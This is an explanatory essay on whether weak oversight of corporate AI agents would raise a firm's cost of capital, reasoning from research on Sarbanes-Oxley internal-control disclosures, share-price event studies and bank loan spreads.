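# Whether capital markets will price deficiencies in AI oversight

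## Internal control reporting and the route from a weakness to the cost of capital

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures meant to keep a company's published accounts free of material error. These procedures set out who may approve a payment, who checks the ledger against the bank, and who reviews the figures before publication. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required US public companies to tell investors when the procedures have a serious gap. Congress passed the Act after accounting scandals ended in restated accounts and bankruptcies. The resulting disclosures form a long public record, which researchers have used to measure how shareholders, lenders, auditors and acquirers respond when a company admits to poor control.

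A similar question is whether capital markets will charge companies more for capital if they supervise their AI agents poorly. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on other systems with limited human direction, and some companies supervise them better than others. Higher financing costs would give the poor supervisors a financial reason to improve. They might also lead those companies to pay for assurance, which is an independent party's examination of a claim, ending in a stated conclusion that others can rely on. The record on accounting controls is a well-documented precedent, but it applies only partly to AI.

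### What companies must report

US companies had to maintain good controls before they had to report on them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required every company that filed reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to maintain cost-effective accounting controls, whether or not it traded abroad. But a company had to disclose a significant control problem to the public only when it changed auditors, according to *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005). Banks were a partial exception because, from 1991, they filed control reports with their regulators.

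Sarbanes-Oxley left the existing duty on internal controls largely unchanged and added disclosure requirements. Under Section 302, in force for periods ending after August 29, 2002, executives must certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have reported their conclusions about the company's controls, and they must disclose significant changes. Section 404(a) requires management to publish a yearly assessment of whether internal control over financial reporting was effective at year-end. Section 404(b) adds an opinion from the outside auditor, known as auditor attestation. Section 404 took effect for larger companies with fiscal years ending after November 15, 2004. Under Section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

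Ge and McVay studied the first disclosures of control weaknesses, from August 2002 to November 2004, and found 261 companies that reported 493 separate problems. Most of the problems stemmed from having too few qualified accounting staff. The disclosing companies were smaller, less profitable and more complex than others. Such firms would tend to pay more for capital even without a disclosed weakness, so every study that compares them with their peers has to account for these differences. Clients of large audit firms were also more likely to report a weakness, other things equal. Ge and McVay suggest that these auditors searched harder because they had more to lose in court. The public record therefore depends on how hard someone looked as well as on how bad the controls were.

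### Three grades of deficiency

Auditors grade control problems under *AS 2201*, the current standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies.

A control deficiency exists when a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or catch misstatements in good time. The fault may lie in the design, because a needed control is missing or would fail even if everyone followed it. It may also lie in the operation, because people do not carry out a sound control or lack the authority or skill to do so. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting, yet falls short of a material weakness. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. (Studies of the first years quote an older wording, "more than a remote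 likelihood".)

Auditors judge the severity of a control deficiency by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. A deficiency can be severe even if no error has occurred. A second control can compensate for a faulty one if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Fraud by senior managers and the restatement of past accounts are among the strong signs of a material weakness.

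The grade also determines who is told about the problem. The auditor reports ordinary deficiencies in writing to management, and significant ones to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. Only a material weakness requires the auditor to publish an adverse opinion on the company's controls. Investors therefore usually learn only of material weaknesses, and a market reaction to "weak controls" is a reaction to the small share of deficiencies that meet the legal definition of that grade.

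Management and the auditor must grade internal control against the same recognised framework, so they share an account of what a control is for even when they disagree about whether it works. The PCAOB's model report uses the example of *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and finance bodies that sponsored a 1980s inquiry into fraudulent reporting. The framework divides internal control into five components: the control environment (the integrity and competence that leaders expect), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals and reconciliations, information and communication, and monitoring.

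### Which companies need an auditor's opinion

Almost every company that files annual reports must give investors management's assessment of its internal controls, but fewer must have an auditor attest to it. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposed rule, describes how the exemptions from attestation accumulated. In 2010 Congress exempted companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. In 2012 it exempted "emerging growth companies", a status that lasts up to about five years after listing but ends sooner if the company grows large, for instance by reaching $1.235 billion in annual revenue. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million.

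Those rules still apply. The SEC did not change the scope of attestation in 2025, but in May 2026 it proposed to cut it sharply. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion in two consecutive years and at least 60 months of public reporting would still need the auditor's opinion. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that 19.2% of public companies, accounting for 93.5% of total float, would meet that test. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a law firm's summary, cites the SEC's estimate that 26.7% of companies would be newly exempt. In a comment letter opposing the plan, the law professor Georgiev (2026) estimated that about 1,600 companies would be newly exempt, or 58% of those that now provide an attestation. These include GE Vernova, which has a float of $144 billion but has reported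 as a separate company for less than five years. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

The SEC argues that attestation is costly, especially for small companies, and hopes the change will lead more firms to go public. In the same release, it concedes that attestation makes management's statements more reliable and may reveal weaknesses that management missed or played down. For AI, the 60-month condition could matter more than the size threshold. Under the proposed rule, an AI developer that went public would not need an auditor's opinion on its controls for five years, however large it was.

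### What an AI oversight deficiency would be

An AI oversight deficiency is a shortfall in a firm's ability to supervise, limit, record or stop what its AI agents do. For example, a retailer might let an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the claim is good and sends the money. To oversee it, the retailer caps each refund and the daily total, logs every decision and the evidence behind it, has an employee review a sample, and can switch the agent off. The accounting distinction between deficiencies in design and in operation fits these controls well. If the retailer caps each refund at $200 but doesn't limit the number of refunds, the design is deficient, because a fraudster can split one large claim into fifty small ones. An employee who approves the daily sample without reading it is a deficiency in operation.

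Internal control over financial reporting, as the PCAOB defines it, includes reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised, and that it detects in good time any unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the accounts. It therefore covers an AI agent that issues refunds. But under the present rules a weakness in overseeing the agent counts as material only if it could lead to a material misstatement, and a loss can leave the accounts accurate. A retailer that pays $3 million to fraudsters and records every payment correctly has misstated nothing. The weakness could be material if, for example, the agent's logs are so patchy that the retailer cannot estimate how many refunds it still owes at year-end, and the sum is large. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, no account balance is at risk.

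On December 3, 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Its title ends "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), says that managers who use AI in financial reporting remain responsible for the accounts and the controls, and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. So the retailer could not blame the agent's vendor for a wrong refund figure. But Hohl's statement was about financial reporting, and most of what an agent can do wrong falls outside that.

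### From a disclosed weakness to a higher cost of capital

The cost of capital is the return that investors and lenders require for funding a firm. A disclosed weakness might raise it because investors expect losses, such as stolen refunds, fines and the expense of repair. It might also add to information risk, the risk investors bear because they cannot judge a firm's prospects precisely. Investors may also take the weakness as evidence about management, reasoning that managers who never checked the refund agent have probably neglected other things. This inference can be unfair to a particular firm but reasonable on average, given how often Ge and McVay traced weak controls to a lack of resources.

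These routes do not all end in the same place. A firm that is going to earn less is worth less, but investors may be content with the same percentage return on the lower price. Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia (2007), in *Accounting Information, Disclosure, and the Cost of Capital*, built a model that keeps the two things apart. In simple form, the price of a share today is

P = [E(V) − C] / (1 + r)

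Here V is the cash the firm will pay out at the end of one period, E(V) is the payout investors expect given what they know, r is the risk-free interest rate, and C is a discount for risk. The discount equals the covariance of the firm's cash flow with the combined cash flow of all firms, divided by investors' total risk tolerance. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. In a large market, only this shared movement affects the discount, because investors can diversify away the rest by holding shares in many firms.

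The cost of capital is then the expected return, E(V)/P − 1. If r is the risk-free rate and H is the ratio of expected cash to the risk discount, E(V)/C, the cost of capital equals (rH + 1)/(H − 1), which falls as H rises. The figures below are invented and assume a risk-free rate of 5%.

| Case | Expected cash | Risk discount | Price today | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness | 110.00 | 5.00 | 100.00 | 10.0% |
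| Losses take a tenth of all cash flow | 99.00 | 4.50 | 90.00 | 10.0% |
| A fixed loss of 4.20 | 105.80 | 5.00 | 96.00 | 10.2% |
| Vaguer information, no loss | 110.00 | 6.05 | 99.00 | 11.1% |

The price falls most, by a tenth, when expected cash and risk shrink by the same proportion, which leaves the required return unchanged. The fixed loss reduces expected cash but not risk, so the remaining cash is slightly riskier per dollar. The required return rises most in the case with vaguer information, even though no cash is lost.

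That last case is what Lambert and colleagues call a direct effect: better or worse information changes what investors believe about future cash while the firm's behaviour stays the same. They suppose that investors receive a report equal to the firm's true future cash flow plus some random noise. After reading it, the covariance investors see between this firm and any other is

covariance after the report = covariance before × (variance of the noise / variance of the report)

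If noise makes up 20% of the report's variance, 20% of the original covariance remains. If poor controls raise the noise share to 30%, 30% remains, which is 50% more risk. The change affects the firm's covariance with every other company, so investors cannot diversify it away. Better information about the firm's own fluctuations affects only one term among thousands, so it barely affects the required return in a large economy.

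Indirect effects come from changes in what people inside the firm do. In Lambert and colleagues' model, managers take a fixed sum plus a percentage of the cash flow for themselves, and better accounting and control systems reduce both. Cutting the fixed sum raises the share price and lowers the required return. Cutting only the percentage raises the price but leaves the required return unchanged, by the same arithmetic as in the second row of the table. Bad refunds that grow in proportion to sales act like the percentage, and a one-off fine acts like the fixed sum. In another of their examples, better information leads the manager to invest more, which brings back some of the risk, though the cost of capital still falls overall. They stress that indirect effects can raise or lower the cost of capital. If a law reduced the managers' percentage at every company at once, the required return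 would rise, because shareholders would take on risk that the managers had been carrying.

The model predicts the direction of effects but not their size. The whole effect works through a correctly measured beta, the usual measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, so the model does not support "information risk" as a separate risk that investors price on top of ordinary market risk. A follow-up paper, *Information Asymmetry, Information Precision, and the Cost of Capital* (Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia, 2009), reaches the same conclusion for markets where some investors know more than others. A study that estimates beta from past prices may miss part of the effect and then attribute it to a separate risk.

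Whether poor oversight of AI agents raises a firm's cost of capital depends largely on whether the risk investors cannot see is specific to that firm. The risk that one retailer's refund agent will misfire is almost entirely specific to that retailer, so an investor who holds five hundred different stocks would pay less for its shares to reflect the expected loss but would not ask for an extra return. Lambert and colleagues discuss a rival model, by Hughes and colleagues, in which information purely about a firm's own peculiarities has no effect on covariances. If many companies run agents on the same few AI models, however, one flaw could hit them together, and a firm with poor oversight would be more exposed to an event that also hurts the rest of the market. In that case, the theory does predict a higher required return.

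### Reading the measurements

Most evidence on share prices comes from event studies, which measure abnormal returns in the days around an announcement. Researchers use data from an earlier period to estimate how a company's share price usually moves with the market. They use that relation to predict the return for each day near the announcement, and the abnormal return is the actual return minus the prediction. If a share that normally tracks the market one for one falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Averaging over many companies removes much of the noise, but not the effect of other news that regularly appears in the same filing, such as poor earnings.

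An event study measures how much a price changed, but not why. Suppose a share pays $10 a year forever and investors require a 10% return, so it costs $100. The price drops to $95 if investors come to expect $9.50 a year, or if they still expect $10 but now require a return of about 10.5%. An event study also measures only the reaction to new information. If investors had already guessed that a company's controls were poor, the formal disclosure moves the price very little, even if the weakness has raised the company's financing costs for years. Small price reactions to disclosed weaknesses are therefore weak evidence that investors do not care.

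Loan spreads measure the effect on the cost of capital more directly. A loan spread is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, and researchers have found it to be tens of basis points wider at firms with disclosed weaknesses. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so 10 basis points on a $1 billion loan cost $1 million a year. Part of any spread covers the losses the lender expects from default, so the spread is not a pure measure of required return. That distinction hardly matters to a borrower deciding whether to fix its controls, since it pays the whole spread either way.

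### The links the chain needs

For poor oversight to turn into a higher cost of capital, several things have to hold.

1. A defined standard. Sarbanes-Oxley reporting has the material weakness test and a recognised framework such as COSO. Without something similar, one company's "deficiency" is another's normal practice.
2. Disclosure. The finding has to leave the building. Significant deficiencies go to the audit committee and as a rule stop there.
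3. Verification. Managers have reasons to overlook their own failures, and a reader who knows this will discount a clean statement that nobody has checked.
4. A penalty for false reports. Section 906 makes a knowingly false certification a crime. Where a lie costs nothing, firms with good and bad oversight will publish the same reassuring words.
5. A loss that reaches investors. If an agent harms customers or strangers and the firm never pays for it, shareholders have no reason to mark the shares down.
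6. Differences between firms. Investors can charge one company more than another only if the reports differ. A warning that every company prints in the same form gives them nothing to sort by.

Some links have substitutes. A public accident, a hostile lawsuit or a leak can stand in for disclosure, and lenders and acquirers can ask questions in private that shareholders cannot. Markets will also react to a large enough loss without an agreed standard, but only after the harm. To reward a firm for good oversight before anything goes wrong, investors need a credible way to distinguish it from its rivals, and most of that comes from the first four links. Sarbanes-Oxley supplies all four for the accounts of larger companies, but its Sections 302 and 404 supply none of them for an AI agent whose mistakes never affect the accounts.

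### When assurance pays for itself

A firm that thinks only of its own finances should buy assurance over its AI agents if

annual saving on financing + annual saving on audit fees + annual saving on deals > annual cost of assurance

This example uses invented round numbers. A company has $2 billion of debt, and an independent conclusion that it oversees its agents well would lower its loan spread by 10 basis points, saving $2 million a year. Its auditor would charge $0.3 million less because it would have fewer concerns. Each year there is a 5% chance that the company sells a $1 billion division, and the buyer would pay 1% more for a business with examined controls, which is worth an average of $0.5 million a year. These benefits total $2.8 million. If the examination costs $1.5 million in fees and $0.8 million in staff time, the company comes out $0.5 million ahead. With the other benefits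 unchanged, it would break even if the spread fell by 7.5 basis points.

If the same company had only $500 million of debt and nothing else changed, its interest saving would fall to $0.5 million and its total saving to $1.3 million, which is less than assurance costs. Its borrowing rate would have to fall by 30 basis points for assurance to cover its cost. When the SEC exempted low-revenue companies from auditor attestation in 2020, it likewise noted that the fixed costs do not shrink with the company.

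Only savings that come from the examination itself belong on the left-hand side. If the retailer puts a daily limit on its refund agent, it stops losing money to fraudsters whether or not an outsider checks the limit, so that saving is a reason to set the limit rather than to hire an examiner. A lower required return on shares is harder to classify. It saves no cash until the company issues new shares, but it raises the value of existing ones, and managers who care about the share price will count that as a benefit.

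A narrow form of such assurance exists for accounting controls. Under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, an auditor can report on whether a previously disclosed material weakness still exists, so a company that has repaired one can have an outsider confirm it. The engagement relies on the definitions and recognised framework of the main standard. An examiner of AI agents would first have to agree on definitions and a framework with the client, and a lender would have to find them convincing before lowering the spread.

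The condition also leaves out what other firms gain. In the model of Lambert and colleagues, each company's disclosures slightly reduce the risk that investors see in every other company, but no company takes that into account when deciding how much to disclose. Some assurance that would be worth its cost to the market as a whole will therefore not be worth it to the firm that pays for it. This is one of the standard arguments for making disclosure compulsory.

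## How shareholders responded to disclosed control weaknesses

Shareholders can bid down a company's stock on the day it discloses a weakness, or they can demand a higher return for as long as the weakness lasts. An event study measures the initial price drop, but researchers have to infer the required return. Four studies published between 2007 and 2009 remain central to the debate, and they disagree. They cover the first years of Sarbanes-Oxley reporting, when many companies disclosed weaknesses within a short period. Among companies worth more than $75 million, the shareholder-advisory firm Glass Lewis counted 313 that disclosed a material weakness in all of 2004 and 586 in the first four months of 2005, according to CFO's *how markets punish material weaknesses* (2005).

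### The fall on the day

*Internal control weaknesses and information uncertainty* (Beneish, Billings and Hodder, 2008) compared 330 companies that made unaudited disclosures of weaknesses under Section 302 with 383 that made audited disclosures under Section 404. Section 302 disclosures brought an average abnormal return of −1.8% and an abnormal increase of 68 basis points in the companies' cost of equity. Section 404 disclosures had no noticeable effect on either.

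Company size partly explains why the audited Section 404 reports moved prices less than the Section 302 disclosures. The Section 404 reports came from larger companies, which analysts and journalists already follow closely, while the Section 302 group mixed large and small. Within that group, the larger companies lost 1.10% and the smaller ones 4.22%. Beneish and colleagues conclude that investors learn more from a disclosure when they knew little about the company beforehand. Small companies may also have had worse weaknesses, since they have less to spend and Ge and McVay found that poor control usually went with too few resources for accounting controls. Prices fell less after a Section 302 disclosure when the company had a high-quality auditor, even though the auditor had given no opinion on the controls.

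Hammersley, Myers and Shakespeare (2008) studied Section 302 disclosures and found that investors reacted to how severe the weakness was, whether management still called its controls effective, how easily an auditor could have tested for the problem, and how vaguely the company described it. One company in their sample disclosed only "certain deficiencies" in the design and effectiveness of its controls, so investors couldn't tell which accounts were in doubt. Another named the quarter, the closing process that had failed and the office move that had disrupted it. According to Weinberger's (2021) summary of this work in *The Impact of Meeting Analyst Earnings Expectations on the Market Response*, investors treated the vaguer disclosures as a sign of greater uncertainty.

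Hammersley and colleagues also showed that other news can easily distort the measured price reaction. Of the 64 special filings in their sample that announced a weakness, 34 also announced a change of auditor and 13 a restatement. They therefore isolated 98 disclosures with no other material news in the three-day window and found an average return of −1.18%. For the 41 of these that involved a material weakness, the average was −2.54%. The samples are small, but these are among the cleanest estimates of how disclosing a weakness, by itself, affected the share price.

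Weinberger's dissertation covers a much longer period, from December 2005 to December 2019, with 760 company-years under Section 404 and 3,586 company-quarters under Section 302. On average, share prices did not fall significantly after a Section 404 disclosure. They fell by about 0.46% over two days when the weakness was new, but rose by 1.33% on the day a company reported a weakness that investors already knew about. Section 302 disclosures had almost no effect, whether or not the weakness was new. This pattern is the reverse of what Beneish and colleagues found. Weinberger points to evidence that managers play down problems in their quarterly certifications, which nobody outside the company checks, so investors may have learned to discount those certifications.

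Earnings mattered far more than controls in his data. Companies usually announce their profits before they file the report that contains the weakness. Those that had missed analysts' forecasts did 2.1 percentage points worse over the two days than those that had met or beaten them, which is more than four times the fall for a new weakness. But his sample contains only companies that analysts cover. Based on Beneish and colleagues' results, these companies should have the mildest reaction, so his figures provide little evidence about the small firms with the 4.22% fall.

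### Inferring the return that investors require

Nobody can look up the return that shareholders require, as one can look up the interest rate on a loan. Researchers estimate it by working backwards from the share price. They collect analysts' forecasts of earnings or dividends for the next few years, assume a growth rate for the years after that, and solve for the discount rate that makes the forecasts worth today's price. The result is the implied cost of equity. In the simplest version, dividends grow at a constant rate forever:

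P = D / (r − g), so r = D / P + g

The implied cost of equity is the return shareholders require, inferred from a share's price and its expected dividends. If a share costs $100 and analysts expect a $6 dividend next year that then grows by 4% a year, the implied cost of equity is 10%, which is the 6% dividend yield plus 4% growth. Published studies use more elaborate models, often based on earnings and book value, but they infer the required return in the same way.

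The method assumes that analysts and investors expect the same dividends. Suppose investors correctly expect $6 but analysts forecast $6.30, which is 5% too high. The formula gives 10.3%, which is 30 basis points above the return investors require. Overestimating long-run growth by half a percentage point adds 50 basis points. Late forecast updates can also inflate the estimate. If a company discloses a weakness and its shares fall 5% because investors expect smaller dividends, but analysts keep their $6 forecast for a month, the implied cost of equity rises to about 10.3% even though the required return hasn't changed.

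Such errors are probably more common at some companies than at others, so they may not cancel out. In the economic analysis behind its 2026 proposal, the SEC lists less accurate analyst forecasts among the things researchers have linked to weak internal control. Part of any measured difference could therefore come from the forecasts.

### Is the difference due to the controls?

Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007), in *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity*, calculated the implied cost of equity in several ways for companies filing their first Section 404 reports. Companies with control weaknesses had a higher cost of equity, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for basic company characteristics and for bias in analysts' forecasts. They concluded that weaknesses do not, on average, directly raise the cost of equity. An earlier draft with the same title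 had reported a marginally higher cost for companies with weaknesses.

Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk*, came to the opposite conclusion. They combined the unaudited disclosures made before Section 404 took effect with the later audit opinions. After controlling for other risk factors, they found that companies with deficiencies had a significantly higher cost of equity and more company-specific and market-related risk. The higher market-related risk fits the model of Lambert and colleagues, in which information affects the required return only through beta.

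Both teams faced a selection problem, because weak controls tend to occur at smaller, more complex and less profitable companies, which would have a higher cost of equity anyway. In the SEC's figures for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, managers reported ineffective controls at 5.2% of filers in the largest size class, 15.7% in the middle class and 41.8% in the smallest.

An example with invented returns shows how much company size can distort a simple comparison. Suppose shareholders require a 9% return from 100 large companies and 12% from 100 small ones, and controls have no effect at all. At roughly the SEC's rates, 5 of the large companies and 42 of the small ones have a weakness. The average required return is then 11.7% for the 47 companies with a weakness and 10.1% for the other 153. Size alone produces this gap of about 150 basis points, which is as large as the highest estimate in the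 literature.

Statistical controls remove this gap if the researcher can measure every trait that matters, but the effect of an unmeasured trait, such as careless management, stays in the estimate. Controls can also remove part of the effect being studied. If poor inventory records cause losses, comparing only companies with similar losses hides some of the harm done by the weakness. Ogneva and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence against a large direct effect in the first year of reporting, but it doesn't show that the total effect is zero.

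Later reviews have not settled how shareholders respond to disclosed control weaknesses. *Internal Control in Accounting Research* (Chalmers, Hay and Khlif, 2018) covered 94 studies and judged control reports generally useful to investors and others. It also notes that earlier reviews differed on the cost of equity. A 2009 review called the findings mixed and asked for more research, while a 2014 review concluded that effective controls are associated with a lower cost of capital.

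### Companies that repaired their controls

A company that fixes a weakness can be compared with itself before the fix. Its industry, its complexity and most of its history stay the same, so those traits can't explain a fall in its cost of equity. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues tracked companies whose auditors confirmed a change in the quality of their controls, including fixes, and found that the cost of equity then changed by 50 to 150 basis points. The SEC cites the largest of these results, which is for companies that had disclosed a deficiency and then received a clean opinion from their auditor. Their cost of equity fell by an average of 151 basis points, after adjustment for the market.

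Repairing controls seems to have improved the accounts too. A companion study by Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, *The effect of SOX internal control deficiencies and their remediation*, examined accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before cash changes hands. Accruals involve estimates, which makes them vulnerable to weak controls. Accrual quality rose at companies whose auditors confirmed a repair, relative to companies that had not repaired their controls. This supports the idea that investors required a lower return because they could trust the figures more.

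The tests cannot rule out that shareholders were responding to something other than the repair, because companies do not choose at random when to fix their controls. In the research that Weinberger reviews, repairs were more likely where companies had more money, a new finance chief with accounting expertise or a more independent board, and sales, gross profit and inventory turnover improved along with the controls. The tests also cannot separate the effect of the repair from the effect of the auditor's confirmation, because they cover only repairs that an auditor confirmed. A company deciding whether to pay for assurance would need to know how much of the 151 basis points it could get by making the repair and announcing it without an auditor.

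### Reconciling the two sets of numbers

A permanent rise of 50 to 150 basis points in the required return would cut a share's price sharply. Take the $100 share from above, with its $6 dividend, 4% growth and 10% required return. If the required return rises to 10.5%, the price falls 7.7% to $92.31 ($6 / 0.065). At 11.5%, it falls 20% to $80. The 68-basis-point rise reported by Beneish and colleagues would, if permanent, lower the price by about 10%, yet they measured a fall of only 1.8% around the same kind of disclosure. A 1.8% fall corresponds to a permanent rise of just 11 basis points, or less if some of the fall reflects lost cash.

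One way to reconcile the figures is that the higher return is temporary. If investors charge extra for T years and then stop, the fall is

permanent fall × [1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^T]

where r is the raised return. The last column of the table shows how long each rise would have to last to produce the 1.8% that Beneish and colleagues observed.

| Rise in required return | Price if permanent | Fall if permanent | Duration that gives a 1.8% fall |
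|---|---|---|---|
| 11 basis points | $98.20 | 1.8% | Forever |
| 50 basis points | $92.31 | 7.7% | 4.4 years |
| 68 basis points | $89.82 | 10.2% | 3.1 years |
| 150 basis points | $80.00 | 20.0% | 1.4 years |

These durations are plausible for weaknesses that companies eventually repair. Among the largest filers with ineffective controls in 2024, the SEC found that about half had also reported them the year before and 11.1% had reported them for four years running. In the smallest class, 69.1% had done so for four years. If investors charged a small company an extra 130 basis points for four years, its shares would fall 4.2%, close to the figure for smaller companies in Beneish and colleagues' sample. The growth rate and required return in this calculation are invented, so the match shows only that the two sets of findings can be consistent.

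Share prices could also have fallen less because investors already expected the weaknesses, but investors would have had to be very confident. For a true effect of 7.7% to appear as a 1.8% fall, they must already have put the chance of a weakness at 78%. For a true effect of 20%, they must have put it at 93%. Glass Lewis found that only about 11% of the companies it examined disclosed any control deficiency between January 2004 and early May 2005. Weinberger cites a study by Hermanson and Ye in which only 27% of companies with problems in their annual Section 404 report had given early warning of them in a quarterly report.

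Still, shareholders' expectations clearly had some influence on their response. *Investor reactions to disclosures of material internal control weaknesses* covers 342 companies that filed their first adverse Section 404 reports between 2005 and 2007. Shares fell when the report was the first news of the weakness and rose when management had already disclosed it, perhaps because shareholders had feared worse. According to Weinberger's summary, Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues likewise found that the cost of equity rose more at companies that had seemed unlikely to report a weakness.

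Measurement error could explain the low end of the range but hardly the high end. In the example, forecasts 8% too optimistic produce a false rise of 50 basis points. A false rise of 150 basis points would require analysts to overstate the dividend by 25%.

An event study would also miss part of the effect if investors reacted slowly. The average company's annual report drew only 28 requests from the SEC's online database on the day of filing and the day after, according to research that Weinberger cites. If hardly anyone reads the report at first, the price may take months to adjust. But a price change over months also reflects much other news about the company, and that news tends to be worse at companies with weak controls.

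The evidence is more consistent with a temporary increase in the cost of equity, which investors partly anticipated and the method somewhat overstates, than with a permanent rise of 50 basis points or more. The lasting effect is probably small, and may be nil, for a large company that analysts follow closely, but a small, little-known one could see a substantial increase while the weakness lasts.

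### What a new kind of control report could expect

Among Sarbanes-Oxley disclosures, those about computer systems are the closest parallel to a report on AI oversight, since in both cases shareholders must judge a technical failing. Weber (2009), in *The Valuation Damage from Financial Systems Weaknesses*, studied companies that disclosed such problems under Section 404. The CFO's *How Sarbox hurts shares* (2008) gives his early results for 47 companies that blamed inadequate computer systems or staff skills. Their shares did 1.5% worse than the market immediately after the disclosure and 22% worse over the year. Companies that reported a repair the following year regained some of the loss.

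The one-year figure is too large to be pure chance. If individual companies' returns vary by 40% a year, the average for 47 unrelated companies would typically be off by about 6 points. But a company that can't afford decent accounting systems is often in trouble already, and comparing its returns with the whole market's doesn't correct for that. *IT internal control weaknesses and the market value of firms*, an event study, found that the market does not necessarily understand or respond to weaknesses in IT systems. The 1.5% figure is safer to apply to AI oversight, though it is also uncertain.

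Even the 0.46% fall that Weinberger measured for new weaknesses would cost shareholders $46 million at a company worth $10 billion. At a company worth $50 million, a 4.22% fall would cost them $2.1 million. The SEC estimated in 2019 that auditor attestation costs $210,000 a year, and paying that forever has a present value of $2.1 million at a 10% discount rate. The small company would therefore break even only if attestation were certain to prevent a fall that was otherwise certain to happen.

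Most small companies have evidently made a similar calculation. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of the companies exempt from attestation bought it voluntarily in 2024. It adds that managers may ignore benefits to the wider market, and that some may prefer not to be examined. But shareholders of small companies seem to have shared managers' doubts about attestation. A 2007 study by Zhang, cited by the SEC, found that when the SEC postponed the requirement, very small companies given a longer delay gained 1.3% in value relative to those given a shorter one. The difference was not significant among larger companies.

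Recent official reviews offer only indirect evidence of a shareholder reward. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, says that attestation generally raises investor confidence. Its evidence on the cost of capital comes largely from new listings. Emerging growth companies, which need no attestation, had wider gaps between buying and selling prices and sold their shares at a deeper discount to the first day's trading price. Those companies also received relief from other disclosure rules, so the studies do not isolate the effect of attestation.

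GAO also describes a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. Before the restatements, auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls and 66% a favourable one. Investors have good reason to give a clean opinion little weight when they price shares if so many restatements follow one.

The SEC warns that the early studies may no longer predict the effects of attestation, because auditors now consider internal controls even when they give no opinion on them. It cites a 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues on the low-revenue companies that the SEC exempted in 2020. Many of these companies stopped buying attestation, and the researchers found no significant decline in the quality of their controls or financial reporting. If attestation changes little inside a company, shareholders have less reason to reward it.

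The first AI oversight reports would probably move share prices most at small companies that few analysts follow, and only where the report described a specific, serious and unexpected failing. Vague reports would be hard to interpret, though the Section 302 evidence suggests that shareholders might penalize a company for being vague. Any effect would be hard to detect if the reports came out with the annual accounts, because earnings news strongly influenced the reactions that Weinberger measured.

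An accounting weakness can also hurt a share price in a way that an AI oversight deficiency does not. Beneish and colleagues attributed the fall in share prices after Section 302 disclosures to doubts about the company's financial reporting. Shareholders use a company's reported figures to value it, and a weakness in accounting controls makes those figures less reliable. If a retailer's AI agent can issue refunds with no daily limit, shareholders may worry about future losses or about management, but they need not doubt last year's profit.

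## How lenders and bondholders responded, and what they ask about AI

A bank that distrusts a company's controls can change almost any part of the loan contract before lending, while shareholders with the same doubts can only pay less for its shares.

Large corporate loans usually come from a syndicate, a group of banks and other institutions that lend together. A loan may consist of several facilities, such as a fixed sum for five years and a credit line the company draws on when it needs cash. The borrower pays a spread over a benchmark rate on each facility, plus fees. The maturity is how long the borrower has to repay, and collateral is property the lenders can seize if it doesn't. The borrower also makes promises, called covenants. A financial covenant limits an accounting figure, for example by capping debt at four times yearly earnings, while a general covenant restricts conduct, such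 as selling assets. Some loans include performance pricing, which moves the spread up or down with the borrower's credit rating or financial ratios.

Lenders use a borrower's accounts to judge the risk of default and, after lending, to check whether the borrower is complying with its financial covenants. Weak accounting controls make the accounts less reliable for both purposes.

### Bank loans after a control weakness

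Banks charge more to companies that disclose material weaknesses. In *Internal control weakness and bank loan contracting*, Kim, Song and Zhang (2011) estimated the difference at about 28 basis points, after controlling for default risk, credit quality and other influences on loan terms. Their sample was 3,164 loan facility-years from companies that filed Section 404 reports between 2005 and 2009.

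On a $1 billion loan, 28 basis points cost the borrower $2.8 million a year, or about $1.4 million if the loan is a credit line and the company has drawn only half of it. If a bank loses 40% of its money whenever a borrower defaults, a spread of 28 basis points would cover an extra 0.7 percentage points in the yearly chance of default. But Kim and colleagues had already controlled for default risk, so they attribute the difference to information risk, meaning that the bank knows less before it signs and has to spend more on monitoring afterwards.

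Banks charged more for company-wide weaknesses, such as poor governance, than for faults in a single account, such as inventory. Kim and colleagues suggest that inside information helps banks more with the narrower problems. A bank that doubts the inventory figure can ask for the stock lists, but it has no equally simple check if senior managers routinely override the controls.

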